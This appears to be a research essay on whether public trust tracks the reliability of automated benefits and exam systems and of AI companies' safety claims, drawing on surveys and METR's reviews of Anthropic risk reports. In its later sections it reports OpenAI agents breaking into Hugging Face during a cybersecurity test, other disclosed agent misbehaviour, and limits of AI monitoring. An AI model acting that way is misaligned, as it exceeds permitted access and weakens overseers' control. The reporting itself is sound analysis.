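Ofqual's algorithm lasted four days in public, while Robodebt continued for about five years after the first legal warning. Part of the reason is probably that Ofqual's errors were easier to see. Students received their grades on the same morning, could compare them with their friends' and could often find out what their teachers had estimated. A benefit claimant who receives a letter at home knows only about her own case, so she may well think the mistake is hers.

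In the United States, the courts have exposed many failures of this kind. *How Do Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* (Gules-Guctas, 2025) examined 71 federal and state court dockets in which people challenged automated decisions about disability, unemployment or food benefits. When officials and contractors turned legal rules into code, flawed data, poor design choices or limits to what the software could represent caused systems to depart from the law. Michigan, for example, averaged wages from quarterly data, although the law required information about particular weeks.

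*Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023), a dissertation on legal challenges to automated government decisions, found that claimants tended to see the decision as an anomaly because it contradicted their earlier dealings with the agency. They then had to persist without knowing what had caused it. Success also depended on whether they could claim a violation of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), a review of ten years of such lawsuits, also stresses the harm that follows when agencies adopt these tools without notice, oversight or accountability.

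Like appeals, court records are a biased sample of failures because they include only the systems that someone sued over. The 71 dockets can therefore show how systems fail but not how often.

There was evidence of trouble in Michigan well before the public heard about it. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of cases that did not involve fraud. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone that August. The state auditor published criticisms in early 2016, and the agency said it generally agreed with them. The 93 percent figure appeared in December 2016, and Wanda Stokes, the official responsible for the agency, apologised a month later. "I really feel horrible about this whole situation," she told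 the Associated Press (2017).

In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of accused parents. The government resigned over the affair almost three and a half years later, in January 2021.

These delays make it harder to measure whether trust tracks reliability. Michigan's residents didn't learn how bad MiDAS had been until 16 months after the agency stopped letting it decide fraud cases alone. Australia's Royal Commission reported more than three and a half years after the government stopped relying on averaged income. If trust follows the news, it will fall after the worst of the errors have ended. A researcher who compared trust with the error rate in the same year could then see trust falling while reliability improved, and conclude that the public had misjudged the agency. But the loss of trust is reasonable, because people have just learned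 that the agency can make serious mistakes for years without stopping.

### Trust in Australia's public services

Australia has the most survey data of the four cases, but the data started too late to show how Robodebt affected trust. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* says the national Survey of Trust in Australian public services began in March 2019, when Robodebt had already been running for years. More than 94,000 people have been surveyed since then, with about 1,000 surveyed each month since July 2021.

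The Australian Public Service Commission's *Australian public services* reports that general trust reached 62 percent in 2020–21, soon after the government promised refunds to people with Robodebt debts. The pandemic makes this figure almost impossible to interpret. Many people were relying on public services more than ever, and rising goodwill could easily have hidden a loss of trust over the debts.

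The Royal Commission held public hearings from late 2022 into early 2023. The Australian Public Service Commission's *About the Survey of Trust in Australian public services* gives general trust as 61 percent in 2023, unchanged from the year before. Trust was apparently 58 percent in 2023–24, since it rose 4 points to 62 percent in 2024–25. That low point came in the financial year that began in July 2023, the month the Royal Commission reported.

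It would be tempting to blame the report for the drop. But the Australian Public Service Commission changed how it measured trust in 2024, and it warns against comparing results from before 2023–24 with later ones. The series therefore breaks at the very point where a comparison would be most useful. (The agency has not always followed its own advice, since it also describes the latest 62 percent as matching the peak of 2020–21.)

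A separate survey of attitudes to democracy had one round just before the report and another just after it. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Satisfaction with Democracy in Australia* (2026) reports that trust in public servants was 45.3 percent in June 2023 and 47.5 percent that November. Over the same period, the share who thought Australia did well at having reliable public services rose from 56.0 to 61.9 percent. The official account of a huge administrative failure did not visibly lower either figure.

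This is weak evidence that Australians didn't care about Robodebt. A national referendum took place between the two surveys, and ratings of most other parts of democracy, including the fairness of elections, also rose. By June 2023, Australians had been hearing about the scheme for years, so anyone inclined to lose trust over it had probably done so already.

Broad questions are also bad at detecting a failure that affects a small group. Suppose a faulty system wrongly accuses 2 percent of adults, and all of those who trusted public services lose that trust. If trust started at 62 percent, it would fall by about 1.2 points. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would probably miss the change. Trust would fall noticeably only if people who had not been accused also lost trust when they heard the news.

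Australians who report greater trust seem to be thinking about service rather than accuracy. Since October 2023, the survey has asked people whose trust has changed to explain why. The Australian Public Service Commission found that they mostly described their own experiences. Those whose trust had risen mentioned shorter waits and better online services, which are little evidence of whether an agency calculates debts correctly.

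Questions about a single agency should be more sensitive. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust and satisfaction with Australian public services* reports that in 2022–23, 63 percent of respondents expressed at least some trust in Centrelink, the benefits service whose claimants received the Robodebt letters, compared with 87 percent for the Australian Electoral Commission. One would expect such a gap after the scandal, but it might have been just as large before, because an agency that can refuse people money has more opportunities to upset them than one that counts votes.

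Surveys also differ on when trust was low. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* reports that trust in public institutions was 38 percent in 2021 and 51 percent in 2025. This series has a low point in 2021, while the series on trust in services has a peak in 2020–21. Anyone could therefore find or rule out a Robodebt effect by choosing one series over the other.

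Michigan's agency said it wanted to "restore public trust in the system". Its final announcement covers reversals, reforms and more than $20.8 million in refunds, but includes no measure of trust.

### Trust in England's exam results

Ofqual added questions about the exceptional grading arrangements to its yearly survey of attitudes to qualifications, run by the polling company YouGov. *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) reports answers from late 2020, a few months after the algorithm's collapse. *Perceptions Survey Wave 20* (2022) covers late 2021, after a second year without exams, in which teachers set the grades and Ofqual used no such algorithm. Respondents to the first survey included teachers, parents, students, employers and about 1,000 members of the general public.

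| Share who agreed | In general, asked in 2020 | About 2020 | In general, asked in 2021 | About 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A levels are trusted qualifications | 82% | 29% | 83% | 32% |
| A level standards are maintained | 50% | 20% | 45% | 25% |
| The A level appeals process is fair | 47% | 30% | 49% | 42% |

The fall in trust from 82 to 29 percent probably reflects the absence of exams more than the algorithm, because the second survey found that trust was almost as low for 2021, when there were also no exams. The algorithm may explain the remaining 3 points, although that difference is close to the margin of error.

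By the time of the 2020 survey, the algorithm could only raise a student's grade above the teacher's estimate. YouGov explained this beforehand, so respondents may have been judging grades that depended mainly on teachers. A person could have distrusted the 2020 results because the algorithm was unfair, or because its removal had made the grades too generous.

Views of the appeals process changed more. Among people who knew about it, the share who thought it fair was 12 percentage points higher for 2021 than for 2020. The rules for appeals differed between the years, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm's absence alone.

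Distrust of the 2020 grades did not spread to A levels as a whole. General trust was about the same as a year earlier, and the share who thought A level marking was accurate had risen from 42 to 49 percent. People's trust had what Lee and See call high temporal specificity, because they distrusted one year's grades without losing trust in the qualification. However, the questionnaire encouraged this distinction by reminding people that 2020 was exceptional and asking for their general opinion separately.

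Neither survey asked about trust in Ofqual itself, so public trust in the regulator could have collapsed while trust in A levels stayed the same. The previous round doesn't help, because Ofqual (2020) noted when publishing the results in July 2020 that they did not relate to the exceptional arrangements.

### When one algorithm's failure hurts another

A failure may also affect agencies that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people. In each, participants read about a failure in public administration and then judged how likely a similar failure was elsewhere. Typically, half read that an algorithm had made the mistake and half that a person had.

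In one story, an algorithm in Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Participants who read this version then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave an average of 5.32. Other participants read that a person had made the Arkansas decision and rated a person in Kentucky, giving an average of 4.84. Longoni and colleagues call the greater tendency to generalise from an algorithm's failure "algorithmic transference".

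The effect appeared in every main study but varied in size.

| Failure | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud, technology workers | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
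| Family benefits, parents | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

With a difference of 0.35, a random person who read about an algorithm has about a 60 percent chance of expecting a second failure more strongly than a random person who read about a human. With a difference of 0.65, the chance is about 68 percent. People who worked in technology still showed the effect, as did people who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. The effect was stronger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

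Longoni and colleagues think the cause is perceived similarity. Psychologists have long found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and the researchers argue that people treat algorithms as another group. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms in different agencies as more similar to each other (5.60 out of 7) than they rated people doing the same work (4.46). In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for about 70 percent of the effect.

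Another study, with 403 people, tested the theory more directly. Some participants read that different states use different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. With this information, the gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. This supports the theory and counts against algorithm aversion as the whole explanation. But the added text nearly gave participants the answer by describing the algorithms as "unlikely to resemble one another".

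The experiments have two weaknesses. In the main studies, nobody rated the second agency without first reading about a failure, so part of the difference could come from opinions participants already held about algorithms. The human comparison is also unrealistic. Participants read about a single person who calculated benefits for a state, and people naturally treat one bad employee as an exception. A story about a badly run office of 500 people might have damaged the reputation of other offices much more.

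The consequences could be serious if the effect holds outside experiments. People who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for benefits they needed if their own state used an algorithm. In another study, 200 people read about a mistake in a system for preventing child abuse. They then rated their trust in another state's police department at 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Expectations of another failure accounted for only 0.36 points of this 1.5-point gap. Most of the gap probably comes from unease about letting an algorithm do such work at all.

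The effect disappeared when a person would make the final decision. After an algorithm had failed in Michigan, the average rating was 5.39 for an Ohio algorithm that would decide alone and 4.30 for one that would only assist a person. The second rating was slightly below the 4.60 average among people who read about humans in both states. The wording may have helped, because participants read that having an algorithm assist a person would "enhance and augment what human intelligence can do".

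Participants were right to prefer human involvement, which was associated with a lower error rate in the real Michigan system. But they seem to have been too easily reassured by it, since staff there still approved thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. The FDA says experts check Elsa's work, but they could also approve errors.

### When it is reasonable to generalise

Longoni and colleagues suggest that transference is "perhaps unwarrantedly" broad, because agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own. Many do, but some agencies use the same system. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State*, write that officials in New York were still using the defective algorithm that had been challenged in court in Arkansas. A participant asked about New York instead of Kentucky would have been right to expect the same failure.

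How far a citizen should generalise depends on how likely the two agencies are to share the fault:

chance that the second system is faulty = s + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the chance that the second system has the same fault as the first, and b is the chance that it is faulty for some other reason. Suppose b is 20 percent. If the systems have nothing in common, s is 0 and the citizen should still put the chance that the second system is faulty at 20 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that they share the fault, her estimate should rise to 44 percent. If she knows that they share it, she should be certain that the second system is faulty.

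Systems from the same supplier may have different faults. In the dockets that Gules-Guctas studied, some errors came from local data and from the translation of particular laws, and these may not recur when another state uses the same software. Systems that share no code can still have the same fault. Australia and Michigan bought nothing from each other, but both averaged income over long periods and accused people who had reported it correctly, so anyone who understood what went wrong in Michigan had good reason to worry about Robodebt.

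The public usually can't tell whether two agencies use the same system. News reports seldom name the supplier, and a government has little incentive to disclose that it uses the same product as an agency caught in a scandal. If officials respond to a scandal elsewhere by stressing that all systems are different, the experiments suggest that people will believe them. That would correct a mistaken belief if the systems really are different, but it would mislead people if they aren't.

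Generalising more from algorithms than from people may also be sensible. Agencies in different states can use identical algorithms, whereas their officials differ even if they had the same bad training. The chance of a shared weakness grows as agencies build more of their tools on a few large AI models. Trust in one agency should then depend partly on what happens at others.

### What regulators say after a failure

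A regulator in trouble can also influence trust by how it responds. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, tested this with 1,568 people in Denmark, chosen to represent the adult population. The experiment did not involve AI. Participants read about realistic incidents in which vegetables with too much pesticide had poisoned people, hackers had stolen data from an unsecured hospital server, or a fault in a bank's computer system had led to excessive fees. The responsible regulator then reacted in one of five ways:

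- It stayed silent.
- It admitted the problem and offered an excuse, such as a lack of resources.
- It admitted the problem and justified its conduct by appealing to shared norms.
- It admitted responsibility and apologised.
- It admitted responsibility and promised to take action.

In a control group, nobody had asked the regulator for a comment. Participants rated the regulator's ability, goodwill and integrity, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

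When the regulator had been too lax, justifications and promises of action were the most effective responses, though neither worked in every case. A justification produced more trust than silence in the food and banking cases, and a promise did so in the data and banking cases. When the banking regulator had been too strict, none of the responses made a significant difference.

The results don't rule out that admitting responsibility helps, since the promise of action included an admission. The apology and the promise together worked better than silence in all three cases of lax regulation, while the excuse and the justification together did so only in the banking case. But the two pairs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't establish whether accepting blame is better than explaining it away.

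Most of the gains in trust were also measured against refusing to comment. Compared with the control group, where nobody had asked for a comment, admitting responsibility produced significantly more trust only in the data case. A good answer may therefore do more to avoid the extra suspicion caused by refusing to comment than to win back trust.

In the food and data cases, the regulator's response affected ratings of its goodwill and integrity but not of its ability. This is a reasonable reaction, because an open explanation is some evidence of honesty but doesn't show that the agency will detect future food contamination. In the banking case, ratings of ability also changed, although participants had learned nothing new about how well the regulator inspects banks.

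A justification and a promise deserve different amounts of trust. A justification defends past conduct, so it can restore trust even if the regulator changes nothing. A promise gives people a reason to expect fewer errors, provided that the regulator keeps it. Participants gave their ratings immediately after reading the response, so they could not find out whether the regulator kept its promise.

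## Do people believe AI companies' safety claims, and are the claims reliable?

If an AI developer's safety audit misses a fault, most people will never find out, whereas some of the people affected by a benefits department's or exam regulator's mistakes notice and complain. Most people also can't repeat the audit, so they have to decide whether to believe the company or someone else who has seen its evidence. Pollsters have often asked Americans whom they trust with AI, and outside evaluators have checked a small number of safety claims in detail.

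### Whom Americans trust

Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest share of any institution listed. State and local government got 19 percent, the federal government and international bodies 20 percent each, and independent experts 43 percent. A company has little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, although the result suits Anthropic's policy proposals, which include mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models.

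About 6 percent of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home, and they trusted every institution more than other respondents did, including international bodies. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of person who adopts new technology early, since using a chatbot may teach someone about the company that made it but not about international bodies.

Other polls have asked about different kinds of trust. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 24 percent of Americans have a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent have none. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in October, asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts were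 the top choice, picked by 48 percent, while 17 percent trusted nobody on the list.

One poll came closer to measuring belief in safety claims. In June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government were disputing the safety of a new model, Verasight asked 1,690 adults "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

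| Poll | What people trusted them to do | AI companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Determine whether a model is safe | 14% (Anthropic) | 30% | Not an option |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Nothing specific | 24% (their leaders) | – | – |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI (pick three) | 21% | 33% (a new agency) | 48% |

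"No opinion" was probably the most defensible answer to Verasight's question, since hardly anyone outside the dispute had seen evidence about the model. Politics may have influenced many of the people who did choose a side. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans were the group most likely to side with the government, then a Republican one, by 38 percent to 9. They may have picked a side in a public quarrel without much thought about which was better at testing models.

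Independent experts did best in both polls that offered them as an option. But an unnamed expert has no record of failures, so respondents can imagine an ideal one. Actual evaluators usually depend on a company for access to its models and data, and the public may know nothing about the terms of that access.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

The OECD asked how well governments would use AI themselves, while other surveys ask how well they would regulate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data, includes two such surveys from 2025. Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries that spring. On average, 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with Singapore highest at 81 percent and the United States lowest at 31 percent. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 44 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate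 AI effectively and 47 percent did not.

The US government's score therefore ranges from 20 percent in Anthropic's survey to 44 percent in Pew's. That 24-point range is wider than the gap between government and companies in any row of the table above. Different survey dates and samples may explain part of the range, but respondents could also reasonably think a government would regulate effectively without wanting it to decide how people use AI.

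People answer differently again when asked about politicians. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 23 percent said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21 percent said the Republicans would, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone who distrusts both parties might still trust a regulator's technical staff.

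Neither Ipsos nor Pew measured how well any government regulates AI. Singapore's government may well regulate it better than America's, which would give Singaporeans good reason to trust theirs more.

### Choosing between public and private authority

People may prefer the government to AI companies only because pollsters ask them to choose between the two. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to test how much this preference matters relative to people's other preferences. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, gave authority to governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

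Whether a proposal favoured safety or innovation made the most difference. People chose proposals that favoured safety about 56 percent of the time and those that favoured innovation about 44 percent, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. The preference for government over firms was only around 3 points. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale, so many who preferred government authority did not reject private authority outright.

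The preference for government appeared in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where the state is less able to govern complex technologies. If so, trust would roughly track the government's ability. But the experiment included only seven countries and no measure of how well their regulators work, so their explanation is still a guess.

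The type of AI also mattered. People favoured giving governments authority over AI used in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference about who should have authority over AI in the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that firms are the main operators of workplace AI. A similar pattern could arise if people think that firms understand workplace AI better, or if they consider the stakes lower.

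Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who trusted technology firms supported AI regulation about as much as people who didn't. This may explain why other polls often find much more support for regulation than distrust of companies. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent of respondents wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. Many of them may think the companies are honest and still want somebody to check.

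### Claims that held up

METR, a nonprofit, has carried out some of the most detailed outside checks of safety claims, including several of Anthropic's reports about its own models. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read an unredacted draft of Anthropic's argument and agreed with the conclusion (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

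Another claim held up despite poor evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the case was a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. But by the time of its review, METR had better reasons to agree, from its own tests and the lack of any public reports of such automation.

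The quality of evidence varied even between reports on the same model in the same month. Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in February, and METR (2026) judged that its evidence was "generally clearly represented". A reader who trusted both reports equally would have been correct to believe the conclusion about automated research, but on much weaker grounds than she thought.

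These successes are also hard to confirm, because they concern events that were unlikely anyway. Even if a model had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be a 95 percent chance that it didn't, so a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the risk was very low. METR's agreement is informed expert judgement, but METR got much of its evidence from Anthropic, so both could have made the same mistake.

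### The claim about the speed of research

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's own research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic has to observe or expect its models' abilities to improve at least twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI has to be a plausible cause of the increase.

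*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with a private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

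The public claim may have been literally true. But if the best estimate is 1.97 and the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, the chance that it exceeds 2 is nearly one half. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below 1.97, so it would have put the chance lower, though still high enough to call plausible. Someone who read only that the factor was not yet 2 would probably have thought the chance was close to zero.

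METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepts Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intends as an early warning. Anthropic's report was therefore more reliable about the overall danger than about how close the company was to that threshold.

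METR also estimated the speed-up itself. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or of 3. METR's October estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the August claim was true.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, took it to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early August, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had now met it, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. An investor who relied on the August wording could have wrongly believed for about three months that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

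### Evidence the public can't see

Few readers could have checked METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

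In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the secret evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure what to make of it. Readers have to take METR's word for how strong the evidence is, and according to Brinsa, METR itself noted that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

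How much they should rely on it depends partly on who controls publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, checked a different part of the August report. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact or veto their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

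A company's veto over reviews can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten claims and finds fault with four, and the company blocks three of those four reviews. The public then sees seven reviews, six of them favourable, and may conclude that 86 percent of the claims are sound, when the true figure is 60 percent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this. For the reviews in November, METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which makes such selection much harder to hide.

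METR's approval is more informative because METR sometimes withholds it. It found the February evidence on automated research inadequate and said in November that Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold.

### Problems that companies disclose

Companies sometimes report their own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an AI model that screens for dangerous content. During those months, Anthropic and anyone else who assumed the classifier was fully working were mistaken. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

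OpenAI had also disclosed 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR later independently investigated the agents' behaviour.

Such disclosures are evidence that a company's controls are unreliable, but also that the company is honest. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year, and one publishes 19 of them while the other publishes 2. People who judge by the published number will trust the second company more. If enough people do this, companies will have a reason to stop disclosing incidents.

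Many safety claims also depend on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on important limitations of the company's own monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Why low trust isn't calibration

The two sets of results can't be compared directly to show that Americans severely undertrust AI companies. Between 14 and 24 percent of Americans express trust in AI companies or their leaders, while METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in all three cases described above.

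The pollsters and METR asked different questions. A person may believe everything Anthropic publishes about its tests and still not want the company to make decisions about AI for everyone else. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent said that the regulations the industry proposes are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said they are meant mainly to protect the public. The 43 percent have a reason to doubt the companies' motives, but they may not think the test results are wrong.

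Three conclusions from one company are also a poor sample of the industry's claims. METR did not pick them at random, and companies that let METR see confidential material, as Anthropic did, may make more careful claims than companies that don't.

Most of the polls also ask about AI companies as a group, so they can't distinguish a respondent who distrusts all of them equally from one who trusts only Anthropic. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) asks about each brand separately, and people say whether they trust it to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". If someone compiled a record of how often each company's claims had held up, researchers could compare it with the order of the brands. Even then, people might trust a brand because they like its chatbot rather than because they believe the company's claims.

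Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened between the two polls. Navigator Research found that from December 2025 to October 2026, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60 to 66 percent, and the share who put AI among their top five political priorities rose from 7 to 21 percent. People were evidently paying more attention to AI, but neither pollster asked whether they had become more sceptical of particular safety claims.

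To find out whether public trust tracks reliability, researchers have to ask about individual safety claims. A public that distrusts every claim will reject true and false ones alike, so the slope of its trust against reliability will be zero.

### Testing belief in individual claims

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested whether people distinguish between AI products with different ratings. The 100 participants, all native German speakers living in Germany or Austria, saw smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a traffic-light label, with green, yellow, or red showing that the product met the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI to a high, intermediate, or low degree. Some also had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through."

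Trust rose with the rating on the label, but the slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can ignore a company's praise for its own product. But the slogans were too vague to count as safety claims. A statement that a model had passed 2,300 test sessions might be more persuasive.

People rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow label. This is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about a product, but it favours the makers of bad products. If labels were voluntary, a company that expected a red label could leave it off and be trusted about as much as if it had a yellow one.

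The labels did not affect how people rated the brands afterwards. If the same is true of real AI companies, a bad result for one model may do little damage to its maker's reputation. However, participants saw 16 unfamiliar brand logos, each on a single product, and may not have remembered which ones appeared with a red label.

Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random to study perceived trustworthiness separately from actual trustworthiness, so a green label was no more accurate than a red one. Her experiment therefore shows that people respond to a rating, but it does not test whether they can tell a sound safety claim from an unsound one.

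To study whether people can tell accurate safety claims from inaccurate ones, researchers would need claims whose accuracy they already know. They could use a narrow claim such as "the model refused 95 percent of the dangerous requests in our test" if an outside laboratory had repeated the test. A claim like "the risk of catastrophe is very low" would be unsuitable because nobody can establish whether it is true. Researchers could collect equal numbers of claims that held up and claims that failed, then ask people how likely each one is to be accurate, from 0 to 100.

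They would also vary the source. The same claim would come from an AI company for some participants, from a government agency for others, and from an independent evaluator for the rest. To avoid attributing false statements to real organisations, the researchers could invent the names and tell participants so. The average ratings might look like this:

| | AI company | Government agency | Independent evaluator |
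|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that held up | 36 | 44 | 61 |
| Claims that failed | 33 | 42 | 57 |

In this example, people hardly distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their ratings of the two differ by only 2 to 4 points for each source, but are about 25 points higher when the source is an evaluator instead of a company. Because half the claims are accurate, the average rating should be 50. People undertrust the company by about 15 points and overtrust the evaluator by 9, even though both make the same claims.

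Participants could object that it is sensible to believe companies less than evaluators because companies have more reason to exaggerate. To address this, the researchers could tell some participants beforehand that half the claims from each source are accurate. If these participants still rated the evaluator's claims 25 points higher than the company's, they would be ignoring that information.

Another version could test how people respond to outside checks. Every claim would come from a company, and participants would read that an outside evaluator had confirmed it, disputed it, or confirmed it but could not publish the evidence. A confirmation with secret evidence should probably raise trust less than one that other experts can examine. If both raised trust equally, a company could redact its evidence without losing any of the credibility it gains from a review.

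The hardest part would be finding enough claims. Some sound more convincing than others for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as technical vocabulary. Suppose this makes their average ratings vary by about 8 points. With 20 accurate and 20 inaccurate claims, chance would often produce a gap of 2 or 3 points between the two groups, however many people took part. With 200 of each, the typical chance gap would be less than 1 point, but outside evaluators would first have to check 400 claims and publish what they found.

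## What brings trust closer to reliability?

A remedy for badly calibrated trust should help people tell reliable oversight from unreliable oversight, rather than simply raise trust. Suppose people trust a reliable agency and an unreliable one equally, at 50 out of 100, and a publicity campaign raises both ratings to 65. People still can't tell the two apart, and they are now less likely to complain about the unreliable one. A remedy that moved the reliable agency to 60 and the unreliable one to 40 would be much more useful, even though average trust would stay at 50.

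In many experiments on remedies, people see an AI system's advice and decide whether to follow it, as a claims officer does.

### Second thoughts and second opinions

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and listed what helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They counted seven experiments with a positive influence, five with a negative influence and six with no clear effect.

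| Influence | What the experiments tried or varied |
|---|---|
| Positive | Making people stop and think, deductive explanations, a second opinion, mental effort |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor impression of the AI, people's assessments of themselves, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations based on examples or features, showing the AI's uncertainty |

Most of these entries rest on one or two experiments, and some, such as a difficult task, are not things anyone would choose as a remedy. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results may not carry over to experienced officials.

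The null result for showing uncertainty is disappointing, because a confidence score could help. If an AI tool reports 95 percent confidence in one answer and 60 percent in another, an official knows which to check. But the result comes from a single experiment, and a score can only help if the tool's confidence matches its accuracy.

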